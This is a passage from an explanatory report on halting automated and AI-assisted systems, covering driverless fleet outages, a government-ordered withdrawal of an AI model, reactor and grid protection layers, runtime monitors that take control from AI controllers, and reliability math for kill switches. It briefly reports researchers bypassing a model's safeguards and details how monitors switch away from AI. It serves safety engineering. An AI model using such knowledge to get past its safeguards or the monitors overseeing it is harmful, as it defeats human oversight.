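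If the link failed, the cars need to be able to pull over without it. If engineers sent the command, Baidu also needs to limit who can stop the whole fleet and test any new command on a few cars first. Testing the command on five cars would have revealed the problem while stopping a twentieth as many cars.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Companies could keep running their existing cars but could not add more or enter new cities. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance safely on its own. Apollo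 Go returned to outlying parts of Wuhan in early August.

### Stopping a fleet in stages

If a fault makes every car dangerous, a company has limited time to bring them in, depending on how quickly the fault does harm. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each car that halts in its lane has a one-in-5,000 chance of causing a serious crash. Halting them all at once would cause 0.2 serious crashes on average. If the company instead directs them to parking places at a steady rate over an hour, they drive for another 500 hours in total.

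If the fault causes one serious crash in every 10,000 hours of driving, those 500 hours add 0.05 crashes, and the staged halt is four times safer. If it causes one in every 1,000 hours, they add 0.5, and the company should stop everything at once. The two options are equally safe at one crash in every 2,500 hours. Cruise's fault was the slow kind, because only a collision could trigger it, so bringing that fleet in over an hour or two would have added very little risk.

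The sum also shows that an immediate halt is far less dangerous when cars have a local fallback, meaning they can find the roadside without a network or remote worker. The company then no longer has to choose so carefully. Spare staff help too, but only if they can start at once. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. These drills would show how long it takes to get extra people answering requests.

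### When the shared part is an AI model

Many organisations now send work to the same few language models over the internet, so one decision can halt a service for all of them. This happened in June 2026. On the 9th, the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the 12th, the US government directed it to bar foreign nationals from both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, though its other models stayed available.

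The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning because weaker models could find the same flaws. The effect on anyone whose software called the model was the same regardless of the cause. A later section discusses whether the government should have this power.

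Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, as a dependent program might. It got a normal answer just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. At 9:59 it got an error saying that the model was not available and recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The error came on a Friday night, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. A person who reads that message can switch models in a moment, but a program will switch only if its developer has already written in the substitute.

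Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, and was to return on the large cloud platforms later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the restored service had a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests, which went to Opus 4.8 instead. A company that had tested its software in early June would therefore have needed to test it again in July.

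Anthropic, Willison and the trade press describe lost access and changed terms, but they report no disruption to a hospital ward, delivery route or water supply. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or utilities could have built anything important on it. A withdrawal after three years of use would be a much harsher test. The organisations most exposed this time were probably the infrastructure providers that Perez lists among the users of Mythos 5. They lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems for at least two weeks, and there is no public record of what they missed.

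### Preparing for a withdrawal

The security executives interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* recommend that organisations list the AI models their important processes use, write a fallback plan for each process and avoid depending on one supplier. The executives sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their advice is sound. It leaves open what counts as a second supplier.

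In June a second model from Anthropic would have been a sufficient backup, but not if the whole company had gone offline. A backup from another company can fail at the same time if both companies rent the same data centre. A hospital outside the United States faces a further problem, because the directive was aimed at foreigners and the US government can cut off both of the hospital's suppliers if they are American. Running a model on its own servers avoids this, but the hospital then has to maintain the model and may have to accept weaker performance.

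The substitute also needs testing in advance, since even a single sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, as an earlier section showed. Nobody should connect an untested model to clinical work during a halt, so for the most serious tasks the first fallback has to be a procedure that staff can carry out without AI. Perez also argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

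When one supplier halts, the others may not have enough capacity for all its customers. Suppose two suppliers of equal size each run at 60% of capacity. If one withdraws its model and all its customers move to the other, demand there reaches 120% of capacity, and even customers who had prepared properly will have to wait. A hospital or carrier can pay to reserve capacity. It can also decide beforehand which jobs to drop, so that a triage message doesn't wait behind routine letters.

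## How is a plant or power grid kept safe when AI helps to run it?

A chemical reactor or power grid that loses its AI may have only seconds to switch to a fallback, whereas an office that loses its AI supplier can take an afternoon to switch to another. Engineers therefore build the reactor's or grid's fallback into the equipment and keep it ready at all times. Most of these protections are older than the AI, which has to work within them.

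### Shutting down in order

In some chemical reactors, two liquids combine and give off heat. Cold water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away, while a stirrer keeps the contents mixed. Cutting power to the whole unit would stop the feed, but also the water pump and the stirrer. The liquid already inside would keep reacting and heating up. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C of warming, so the heat would build up faster and faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel.

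Operators therefore stop the feed first and keep cooling and stirring until the remaining liquid has reacted. Then they lower the pressure and finally switch off the pumps. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown.

### From the sensor to the closed valve

Several layers protect the vessel if the pressure rises anyway. The pressures here are invented, but the order of the layers is typical.

| Pressure | Layer | What happens |
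|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | Normal control | Adjusts feed and cooling |
| 12 bar | Alarm | An operator cuts the feed |
| 14 bar | Safety instrumented system | Closes the feed valve automatically |
| 17 bar | Relief valve | Opens and lets gas out |
| Vessel leaks or bursts | Containment | Walls and drains hold what escapes |

Suppose the cooling pump fails and the pressure climbs by 1 bar a minute. At 12 bar an alarm sounds, and the operator has two minutes to cut the feed before the next layer acts. Staff at La Porte misread their alarms, so a plant should not rely on this layer alone.

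When the pressure reaches 14 bar, the safety instrumented system acts without the operator, using its own sensors, logic and valves. Three pressure sensors report to a small computer that runs one short, fixed program. The computer acts only when at least two of them read above 14 bar, so a single faulty sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a stop. It cuts the current to a pilot valve, which releases the compressed air holding the feed valve open, and a spring pushes the feed valve shut. This takes about six seconds. The system also starts a standby cooling pump.

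The pressure keeps rising for a while because the vessel still contains liquid that hasn't reacted, much as a patient still has insulin under the skin after a pump suspends. The peak is

$$P_{\text{peak}} = P_{\text{trip}} + r\,t + \Delta P$$

where *r* is the rate of rise, *t* is the six seconds (a tenth of a minute), and Δ*P* is the further rise from the leftover liquid. If the leftover liquid adds 1.5 bar, the peak is 14 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 15.6 bar, and the relief valve stays shut. If enough unreacted liquid had built up to add 4 bar, the pressure would be heading for 18.1, and the relief valve would open at 17.

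Pressure lifts the relief valve against a spring, so this layer needs no electricity or software. The escaping gas goes to a flare or a collecting tank. But the valve must be wide enough to release gas as fast as the reaction makes it, and a runaway reaction can make gas faster than the designers allowed for.

### Tripping when the power fails

The feed valve in this example is fail-safe because it closes whenever it loses current. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in industry, although IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, does not require it.

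The drawback is more spurious trips, since a blown fuse now shuts down a healthy plant. Each restart also repeats the filling and heating stages, which are usually riskier than steady running.

Some jobs still need energy. A spring can close a valve, but it can't pump cooling water, so cooling needs a backup supply or a raised tank that drains by gravity. Engineers choose separately which position each valve takes when power fails, so the feed valve closes while the valve on the raised tank opens. Systems that flood a room with firefighting gas are often designed to need power to release it, because an accidental release could suffocate people.

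### Keeping the AI within limits

An AI on this reactor might choose the feed rate, temperature and cooling to make more product with less energy. Under the usual design rule, the AI can choose any settings within fixed limits, and a separate, simpler system enforces those limits. The safety instrumented system takes no commands from the AI, just as a warehouse robot's scanner takes none from the route planner.

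The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries support this separation in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because they can invent plausible but false information.

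The limits have to cover combinations of settings as well as each setting separately. Suppose the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat at the highest permitted feed rate, and the cooling removes 400 kilowatts at its lowest permitted setting. Each setting is acceptable by itself, but if the AI applies both at once, the vessel gains 100 kilowatts and heats up.

An AI can also use up the safety margin without crossing any limit. If the reactor produces more at higher pressure, the AI may run it at 11.5 bar instead of 10. After a cooling failure, the pressure would then reach 14 bar in two and a half minutes instead of four. Ordinary fluctuations would also set off the 12-bar alarm more often.

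Researchers have designed similar limits for power grids. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) places a safety layer between an AI scheduler and a microgrid, a small local power network. The layer changes commands only as much as safety requires, and it works without information about how the scheduler chooses them. In simulations with severe swings in renewable power, it kept the voltage within limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a safety module that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and corrects it if necessary.

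A safety check has to establish both that the next step is safe and that the system could still recover afterwards. A car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can stop it from crashing.

### The simplex arrangement

The simplex arrangement adds that requirement. It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. A monitor connects one or the other to the plant. In each control period, the following happens:

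1. The advanced controller reads the state of the plant and proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command could take the plant by the end of the period.
3. If the plant would stay safe and the simple controller could still keep it safe from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the monitor discards the command and gives control to the simple controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. Any check for recoverability has to allow for the time physical equipment takes to respond.

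The waterworks tank from the first section shows where the last recoverable state lies. Its level rises 1 centimetre a second and keeps rising for 25 seconds after the valve starts to close, so the valve must start to close while the water is at least 25 centimetres below the rim. Because the sensor reports only every 10 seconds, the monitor has to switch at 35 centimetres below the rim, or the next reading may come too late. If the AI had proposed pumping at half speed, the monitor could have waited until 17.5 centimetres, so when it must switch depends on the proposed command as well as the level.

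Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, express this as a formula. They first construct a function *h* of the plant's state *x*, called a barrier certificate. It is negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is positive, the simple controller can keep the plant safe. For a proposed command *u*, the monitor estimates the value *h* will have one control period later, written *ĥ*(*x*, *u*), and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate, *λ*(*u*). It switches to the simple controller when

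$$\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0 \quad \text{or} \quad x \notin \mathcal{A}_r(u)$$

The monitor switches control away from the AI if one more period under the AI's command could leave the plant unrecoverable. The set $\mathcal{A}_r(u)$ contains the states from which the command can't push the plant past an operating limit within that period. Outside this set, the error estimate may not hold, so the monitor switches regardless of the estimate. The AI gets control back only when the plant is likely to stay clear of the switching point for several periods, because otherwise the two controllers would keep alternating.

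### Tests on a microgrid and a robot

Damare and colleagues tested their design in an industry-standard power simulator, on a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the monitor checked it every 3.2 milliseconds.

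To test the handover, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit. The monitor therefore restricted the AI's operating range very little, and no human could have timed the switch so closely.

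When the neural network was in control, it never triggered a switch in the 100 performance runs for each setup. It brought the voltage to its target in an average of 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on the setup, compared with 102 to 116 for the conventional controller. The researchers also tried to mislead the network into an unsafe command with specially constructed inputs. At most 0.008% of their attempts succeeded, and the monitor switched in time.

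The safety proof applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid. In the setup for the handover test, the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08%. The monitor switched 0.46% below the limit, so the mismatch was too small to matter. A real microgrid with ageing parts could differ from its model by more.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested the method on a physical wheeled robot following a path. The robot's AI had learned to steer by imitation, and the monitor could choose among several fallback controllers. This setup kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults. The monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The worst case was less than a tenth of the robot's control period, but it would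 be too slow for the microgrid, which needs a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the AI does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A fallback that holds the voltage steady but ignores fuel costs is good enough until someone repairs the AI.

The monitor and the simple controller must keep running, however. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a crash in their operating system would leave the plant unprotected, so they need a watchdog or a separate computer. They also need accurate measurements, preferably from sensors that the AI does not use.

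### Why disconnection can spread a blackout

The reactor has a safe state in which it is cool and at low pressure. A power grid has no equivalent, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights depend on its power. Engineers therefore design its protections to disconnect as little as possible.

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on equipment such as a power line. When it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line, it opens a circuit breaker. The relays nearest the fault typically act within about a tenth of a second. Relays farther away wait slightly longer, so they disconnect a larger area only if the nearer ones fail.

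Disconnecting one line puts more load on the others. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts (MW), together bring 900 MW to a city. If one disconnects, the other two have to carry 450 MW each. If their relays then disconnect them, the city loses power.

A failure of this kind spread across the north-eastern United States and Canada in August 2003. Lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected, and the extra load made other lines disconnect. About 50 million people lost power. The alarm software in the Ohio utility's control room had failed earlier that afternoon, and the operators didn't know it.

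To prevent such a cascade, grid operators limit the total load so that the remaining lines can carry it if any one fails. For the three lines to the city, that limit is 800 MW, or about 267 MW on each. An AI given only each line's 400 MW rating might run them at 300 MW each to save money, and each line would appear safe.

### Shedding load in stages

When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply. The remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse. Relays prevent this by cutting off blocks of customers in stages, which engineers call load shedding.

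The frequency *f* changes at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H} \cdot \frac{\Delta P}{P}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the shortage and *P* the total demand. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply that demand. Take an invented grid with a demand of 10,000 MW and an *H* of 5 seconds, which suddenly loses 1,200 MW of supply. Its relays cut off 500 MW of customers at each of three frequencies.

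| Event | Time after the loss | Shortage left | Frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station fails | 0 s | 1,200 MW | Falls 0.72 Hz a second |
| First cut, at 59.3 Hz | 1.0 s | 700 MW | Falls 0.42 Hz a second |
| Second cut, at 59.0 Hz | 1.7 s | 200 MW | Falls 0.12 Hz a second |
| Third cut, at 58.7 Hz | 4.2 s | None (300 MW surplus) | Rises 0.18 Hz a second |

The table leaves out reserve power. Batteries and other generators might cover the last 200 MW before the third cut, making it unnecessary. Cutting off all 1,500 MW at the start would have removed that chance. Nobody could approve the first two cuts in time, so this protection has to work without a person or a remote AI model.

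Halting an AI can itself unbalance a grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that delays household appliances until electricity is cheaper. Suppose such a system is holding back heaters in 500,000 homes, each of which draws 2 kilowatts when on. If the system halts and every heater switches on at once, demand jumps by 1,000 MW, nearly as much as the grid lost when the power station failed. Each heater should therefore wait for a random interval before it resumes normal operation.

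### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

AI in control rooms mostly advises people. According to CISA, predictive models typically work close to the equipment and detect early signs of faults, while companies typically use language models in their business offices. But AI's role is no longer purely advisory. Some local controllers already run small trained models that balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state, and RAND reports that grid operators have begun to use AI to isolate faults as well as to monitor lines.

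Larger projects are still in testing. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that support grid operators in real time. One of the department's laboratories is working with Amazon on AI that could help operators make decisions such as which lines to shut off during a wildfire. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes a researcher there as saying that the aim is to "augment human oversight". In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, cited in POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, 42% said that their companies were still exploring AI or in the early stages of using it.

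CISA's voluntary guidance advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It says they should be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, and should set thresholds for doing so when the AI performs badly. Their safety and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and they should agree with suppliers on when the operator may disable AI features in purchased equipment.

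This advice is sensible, but it includes no figures for the thresholds, and human approval helps only with decisions that can wait for a person. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem may escalate before operators notice it. A fast process therefore needs automatic limits like those described above, with people supervising the slower decisions.

Manual operation also needs people who have kept in practice. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

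Even skilled staff may find it harder to run one part of a grid manually while neighbouring operators keep using AI. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and found that its performance began to decline as more operators gained AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected actions. The simulations did not test a halt, but an operator that switches off its AI would be in much the same position. Neighbouring operators should probably practise together for such a halt.

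### The Triton attack

In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It targeted the plant's safety instrumented system and could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. An attacker who disabled those controllers and then made other equipment malfunction could have caused a disaster.

The malware was discovered because it halted the plant. A press article reposted by InfoSec News reports that a safety system first shut the plant down in June 2017, and that staff blamed a mechanical glitch. In August several more systems tripped, and the owners called in investigators. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to a failed check of the controller's code, after which the controller went to its safe state. The fail-safe design worked, but it was partly luck that the attackers' error caused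 a visible shutdown before they could do any damage.

According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, Triton exploited no inherent vulnerability in the safety controllers. Restricting access to the controllers therefore matters at least as much as fixing their software. Controllers that accept a new program only while a physical key is turned are much harder to alter remotely. After an unexplained automatic shutdown, staff should also compare the controller's program with a trusted copy before restarting the plant. This check might have exposed Triton in June 2017.

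An AI connected to a safety system could give an intruder another way in. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network, and using one-way transfers when data must reach business networks. With a one-way link from the safety controllers, the AI could still use their readings, but neither the AI nor an intruder who had taken it over could send a command back.

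## How can anyone show that a halt will work when it is needed?

A halting function can break without anyone noticing, because on most days it is not needed. Many machines cut their power through a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet. After repeated use, the relay's metal contacts can weld together. The machine then runs as usual, and nobody discovers the fault until someone presses the emergency stop and the machine keeps going.

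Safety relays guard against welded contacts by using two sets in series and a circuit that checks whether both have opened. If one set welds shut, the other still cuts the power, and the circuit blocks the next start. Many faults give no such sign. A shutdown valve can rust in the open position, or sludge can plug the pipe to a pressure sensor, and people discover the fault only when they test the equipment or need it.

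### The probability of failure on demand

Engineers express the risk from hidden faults as the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a halting function fails when it is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also define it as the average share of time the function is out of action. The two definitions give the same number if the danger is equally likely to arise at any time.

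Take a single channel, meaning one path by which a halt can happen. Hidden dangerous faults occur in it at a constant rate λ, and every *T* hours a full test finds and repairs any fault. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance starts at zero and climbs steadily to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

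$$\text{PFD} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. If a plant's cooling fails once every ten years and this channel is the only protection, an accident will happen about once every 2,300 years. A company with 1,000 such plants can expect an accident every two or three years.

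Testing more often helps as much as buying better parts. Monthly tests would cut the figure to 0.00037.

The hard part is estimating λ. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with twice this fault rate, tested yearly, would pass about 56 tests on average before failing one. A clean record at a site with one such component therefore gives almost no information about λ. With 25 such components, a site can expect a failed test about every two years, which is why operators pool their records.

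### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, explains that the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that act less than about once a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

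| Level | PFD, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if often needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A reactor's shutdown valve belongs in the middle column, and a warehouse robot's scanner, which may stop the robot many times a day, belongs in the right-hand one. The single channel above, at 0.0044, falls within the SIL 2 range, but to qualify for that level the system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design, document and check it.

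The probability of failure on demand (PFD) has to cover the whole halt. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the PFDs of the sensors, the logic and the final element, such as a valve. Suppose a plant's sensors have a PFD of 0.0002, its safety computer 0.0001 and its single valve 0.009. The total is 0.0093, and spending more on sensors would be a waste because it could lower that total by at most 0.0002.

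### When two channels fail together

Adding a second channel, so that either can halt the machine, makes a failed halt much less likely if the two channels fail independently. The chance that both have failed at time *t* is then (λ*t*)², and its average over the interval is (λ*T*)²/3, which is 0.000026, or about 1 in 39,000.

Real channels also fail for shared reasons. A flood can reach both, or a technician can miscalibrate both on the same morning. The usual method assigns a fraction β of all dangerous faults to shared causes and treats these as a single extra component that can defeat both channels:

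$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\left[(1-\beta)\lambda T\right]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

With a β of 5%, independent faults contribute 0.000023 and shared faults contribute 0.00022, or 90% of the total. The total is about 0.00024, nearly ten times the figure for independent channels. Adding a third channel with the same weaknesses would barely change it.

Changing the test dates would do more. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide to reliability calculations, distinguishes testing both channels at once (synchronous) from testing them at different times (staggered). If technicians test each channel once a year but six months apart, a shared fault can stay hidden for at most six months instead of a year, provided they check the other channel as soon as they find one has failed. In this example, the PFD drops to about 0.00012 without new equipment.

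Sharing is most dangerous when a kill switch depends on the same power, network or software as the AI it has to stop. The formulas hold only if an emergency is no more likely when the halt is broken than when it is working. Suppose a warehouse's remote stop runs on the same server as the robots' route planner, and one emergency in ten begins with that server freezing. The halt will then fail in at least one emergency in ten, because a frozen server can't send a stop command, yet the calculation may still give 0.00024. Monthly tests won't expose the error either, because the server is working whenever anyone runs the test.

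Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the PFD for functions that operate independently of the normal controls, and they add any shared supply, such as electrical power, as a separate item in the sum. A designer can separate the halt from the AI or make the loss of the shared part trigger the halt. Sharing power or a radio link does little harm if the brakes apply when the power fails and the robot stops when messages cease. Shared software is harder to handle, because a faulty program may keep sending the message that lets the robot move.

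### Incomplete tests and slow repairs

A yearly test seldom checks everything. A technician who feeds an artificial high-pressure signal into the safety computer can confirm that the valve closes, but won't discover that sludge has plugged the pipe to the real sensor. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, uses a separate term for failures that tests do not reveal. If the yearly test of the single channel misses a tenth of the dangerous faults, and these stay hidden until a ten-yearly overhaul, the PFD nearly doubles, from 0.0044 to 0.0083.

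Repairs also matter if the plant keeps running during them. Lundteigen and Rausand compare two ways of doing a month-long repair on a redundant pair. Disconnecting only the broken channel adds 0.00004 to the PFD. Disconnecting both adds 0.0015, about 57 times as much as all the independent hidden faults add. Bypassing an AI's kill switch during an upgrade while the AI keeps running is the same mistake as disconnecting both channels.

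### Spurious trips and voting

A halt that triggers at the slightest sign of danger will seldom miss a real danger, but it will also cause more spurious trips, and the restart after each one can be dangerous.

Voting lets a designer reduce both kinds of failure. The table compares four arrangements of pressure sensors, under the same assumptions as above about hidden faults, yearly tests and shared causes. Each sensor also gives a false high reading once every ten years on average. Staff repair the sensor within a day, and 5% of false readings have a shared cause.

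| Sensors | Rule for halting | PFD | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It reads high | 0.0044 | 10 years |
| Two | Either reads high | 0.00024 | 5 years |
| Two | Both read high | 0.0085 | About 200 years |
| Three | Any two read high | 0.00029 | About 200 years |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly doubles the chance of missing a real emergency, because either one can block the halt. Two-out-of-three voting almost matches the best figure in each column, which explains why plants so often pay for a third sensor. This result is slightly optimistic, because the simple β method uses the same shared-cause term for three sensors as for two, even though three pairs could now fail together. SINTEF's method adjusts the term for the voting arrangement.

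Spurious trips can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive halt. If real emergencies come once in ten years, replacing one sensor with two, either of which can trigger the halt, prevents about 0.0004 accidents a year but causes nearly 0.1 extra trips. If more than about 1 in 230 restarts led to an equally serious accident, the second sensor would make the plant more dangerous.

Voting among three copies of one AI model adds almost no protection, because copies given the same input will usually make the same mistake, which puts β close to 100%. Models from different companies are better, but they may have been trained on much of the same data, and nobody has a reliable β for them.

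### Why software needs a different number

A valve rusts and a technician can make it as good as new, but a program doesn't wear out. If a program mishandles two stop commands that arrive together, the mistake is there from the first day, and a yearly test won't find it unless the test sends two commands together.

RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats on-demand software as a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same chance of failure regardless of how many came before. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) in IEC 61508 relates mainly to hardware, with its faults, tests and repairs. The formula λ*T*/2 is wrong for a program because a program does not steadily accumulate faults that a test could reset.

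Testers can still estimate the chance of failure, *p*, by halting the system many times. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, they need so many successes that a worse program would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

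If a halt works in all *n* trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Two hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, at that level of confidence.

The lower the claimed failure rate, the longer it takes to test. If halting and restarting a robot takes ten minutes, 3,000 trials take 500 hours. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, or nearly seven months of continuous testing. If a trial fails and the testers fix the bug, they must restart the count, because the corrected program is a different program. A plan that allowed for one failure from the outset would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. A company that updates its halting software every month may never finish testing,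 which is another reason to keep that software separate from an AI that changes often.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real demands. Three thousand stops of an idle robot beside its transmitter are weak evidence that a loaded robot behind a steel rack will stop. If a tenth of real emergencies occur while the network is congested, about 300 of the 3,000 trials should take place on a congested network. Those 300 trials support only a claim that the failure rate during congestion is below 1 in 100, so a tester who is worried about congestion needs more trials under that condition.

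### Fault injection

Random trials seldom include the rare conditions in which halts fail, so testers create those conditions on purpose, a method called fault injection. They write down the safe state and the time allowed for reaching it, then break something and measure what happens. They might freeze the AI's process, cut the network, fill the disk or send a stop command twice. The microgrid researchers in the previous section used this method when they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up.

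The waterworks tank from the first section shows what such a test can find. Its automatic rule closes the valve when the water reaches a mark. If a tester freezes the level sensor at a low reading, the tank will overflow, because the rule never receives a high reading. Ordinary fillings would not reveal this flaw. The remedy is a second trigger that stops the pump if the reading hasn't changed after a minute of pumping.

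Fault injection finds only the failures that testers think to cause, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A system with 20 parts that can each fail in one way has 20 single faults, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The results also don't give a failure rate unless the testers know how often each fault occurs in service.

### Proving the small part correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of cases. An engineer states a property precisely, for instance that a motor's power signal turns off within two program cycles of a stop command and stays off until a person resets it. Software then checks whether any possible sequence of inputs could violate the property. If one could, the software reports that sequence, so the engineer can easily reproduce the bug.

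Verification works best on a small component. A halting program with ten on/off inputs and four internal modes has 4,096 possible combinations, and a computer can check them all in moments. An AI that reads greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 10^1,800 possible inputs, too many to check one by one. Researchers can prove limited properties of some neural networks, but nobody can state precisely what "recognises a person" means for every picture. Engineers therefore verify the small program that can stop the AI.

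The proof covers only the property the engineer states. If that property leaves out power cuts, a motor that restarts by itself when the power returns may pass. A proof about a program also doesn't cover hardware faults, such as a relay whose contacts have welded, so the hardware still needs tests and an estimate of its failure rate, λ.

### Live drills

A live drill tests every step from the trigger to the fallback, with the people who would be on duty. It can reveal an out-of-date phone number or a nurse who doesn't have the password, and it measures the delays in the time budget. A timed drill at three in the morning is more informative than one that staff have prepared for all week.

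Stopping an entire plant for practice is costly, so operators can test a shutdown in parts. While the plant runs, they may move a shutdown valve a tenth of the way and back, which shows that it hasn't seized but not that it seals. They can test full closure during planned maintenance. A real halt can also count as a test if somebody records how long each step took. Hospitals and warehouses can begin with one ward or one robot, since a drill that goes wrong can hurt people.

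Drills can't establish the very low failure rates that hardware calculations produce. After twenty successful drills with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 14%. For a halt that depends on a person, a limit based on drills may be the most defensible figure available.

### The person who has to press the button

If an operator fails to react in one emergency in ten and the button fails in one in 230, the halt as a whole fails in just over one in ten, so a more reliable button would barely reduce the overall failure rate.

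The escalator accident at Davis station in February 2026 that led to Steven McCluskey's death was a failure of this kind, because nobody pressed the stop button. More than a dozen people passed him and two briefly tried to help, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which relays reports by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when an employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, but Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by had called 911 after about 18 minutes and that the call brought the transit staff.

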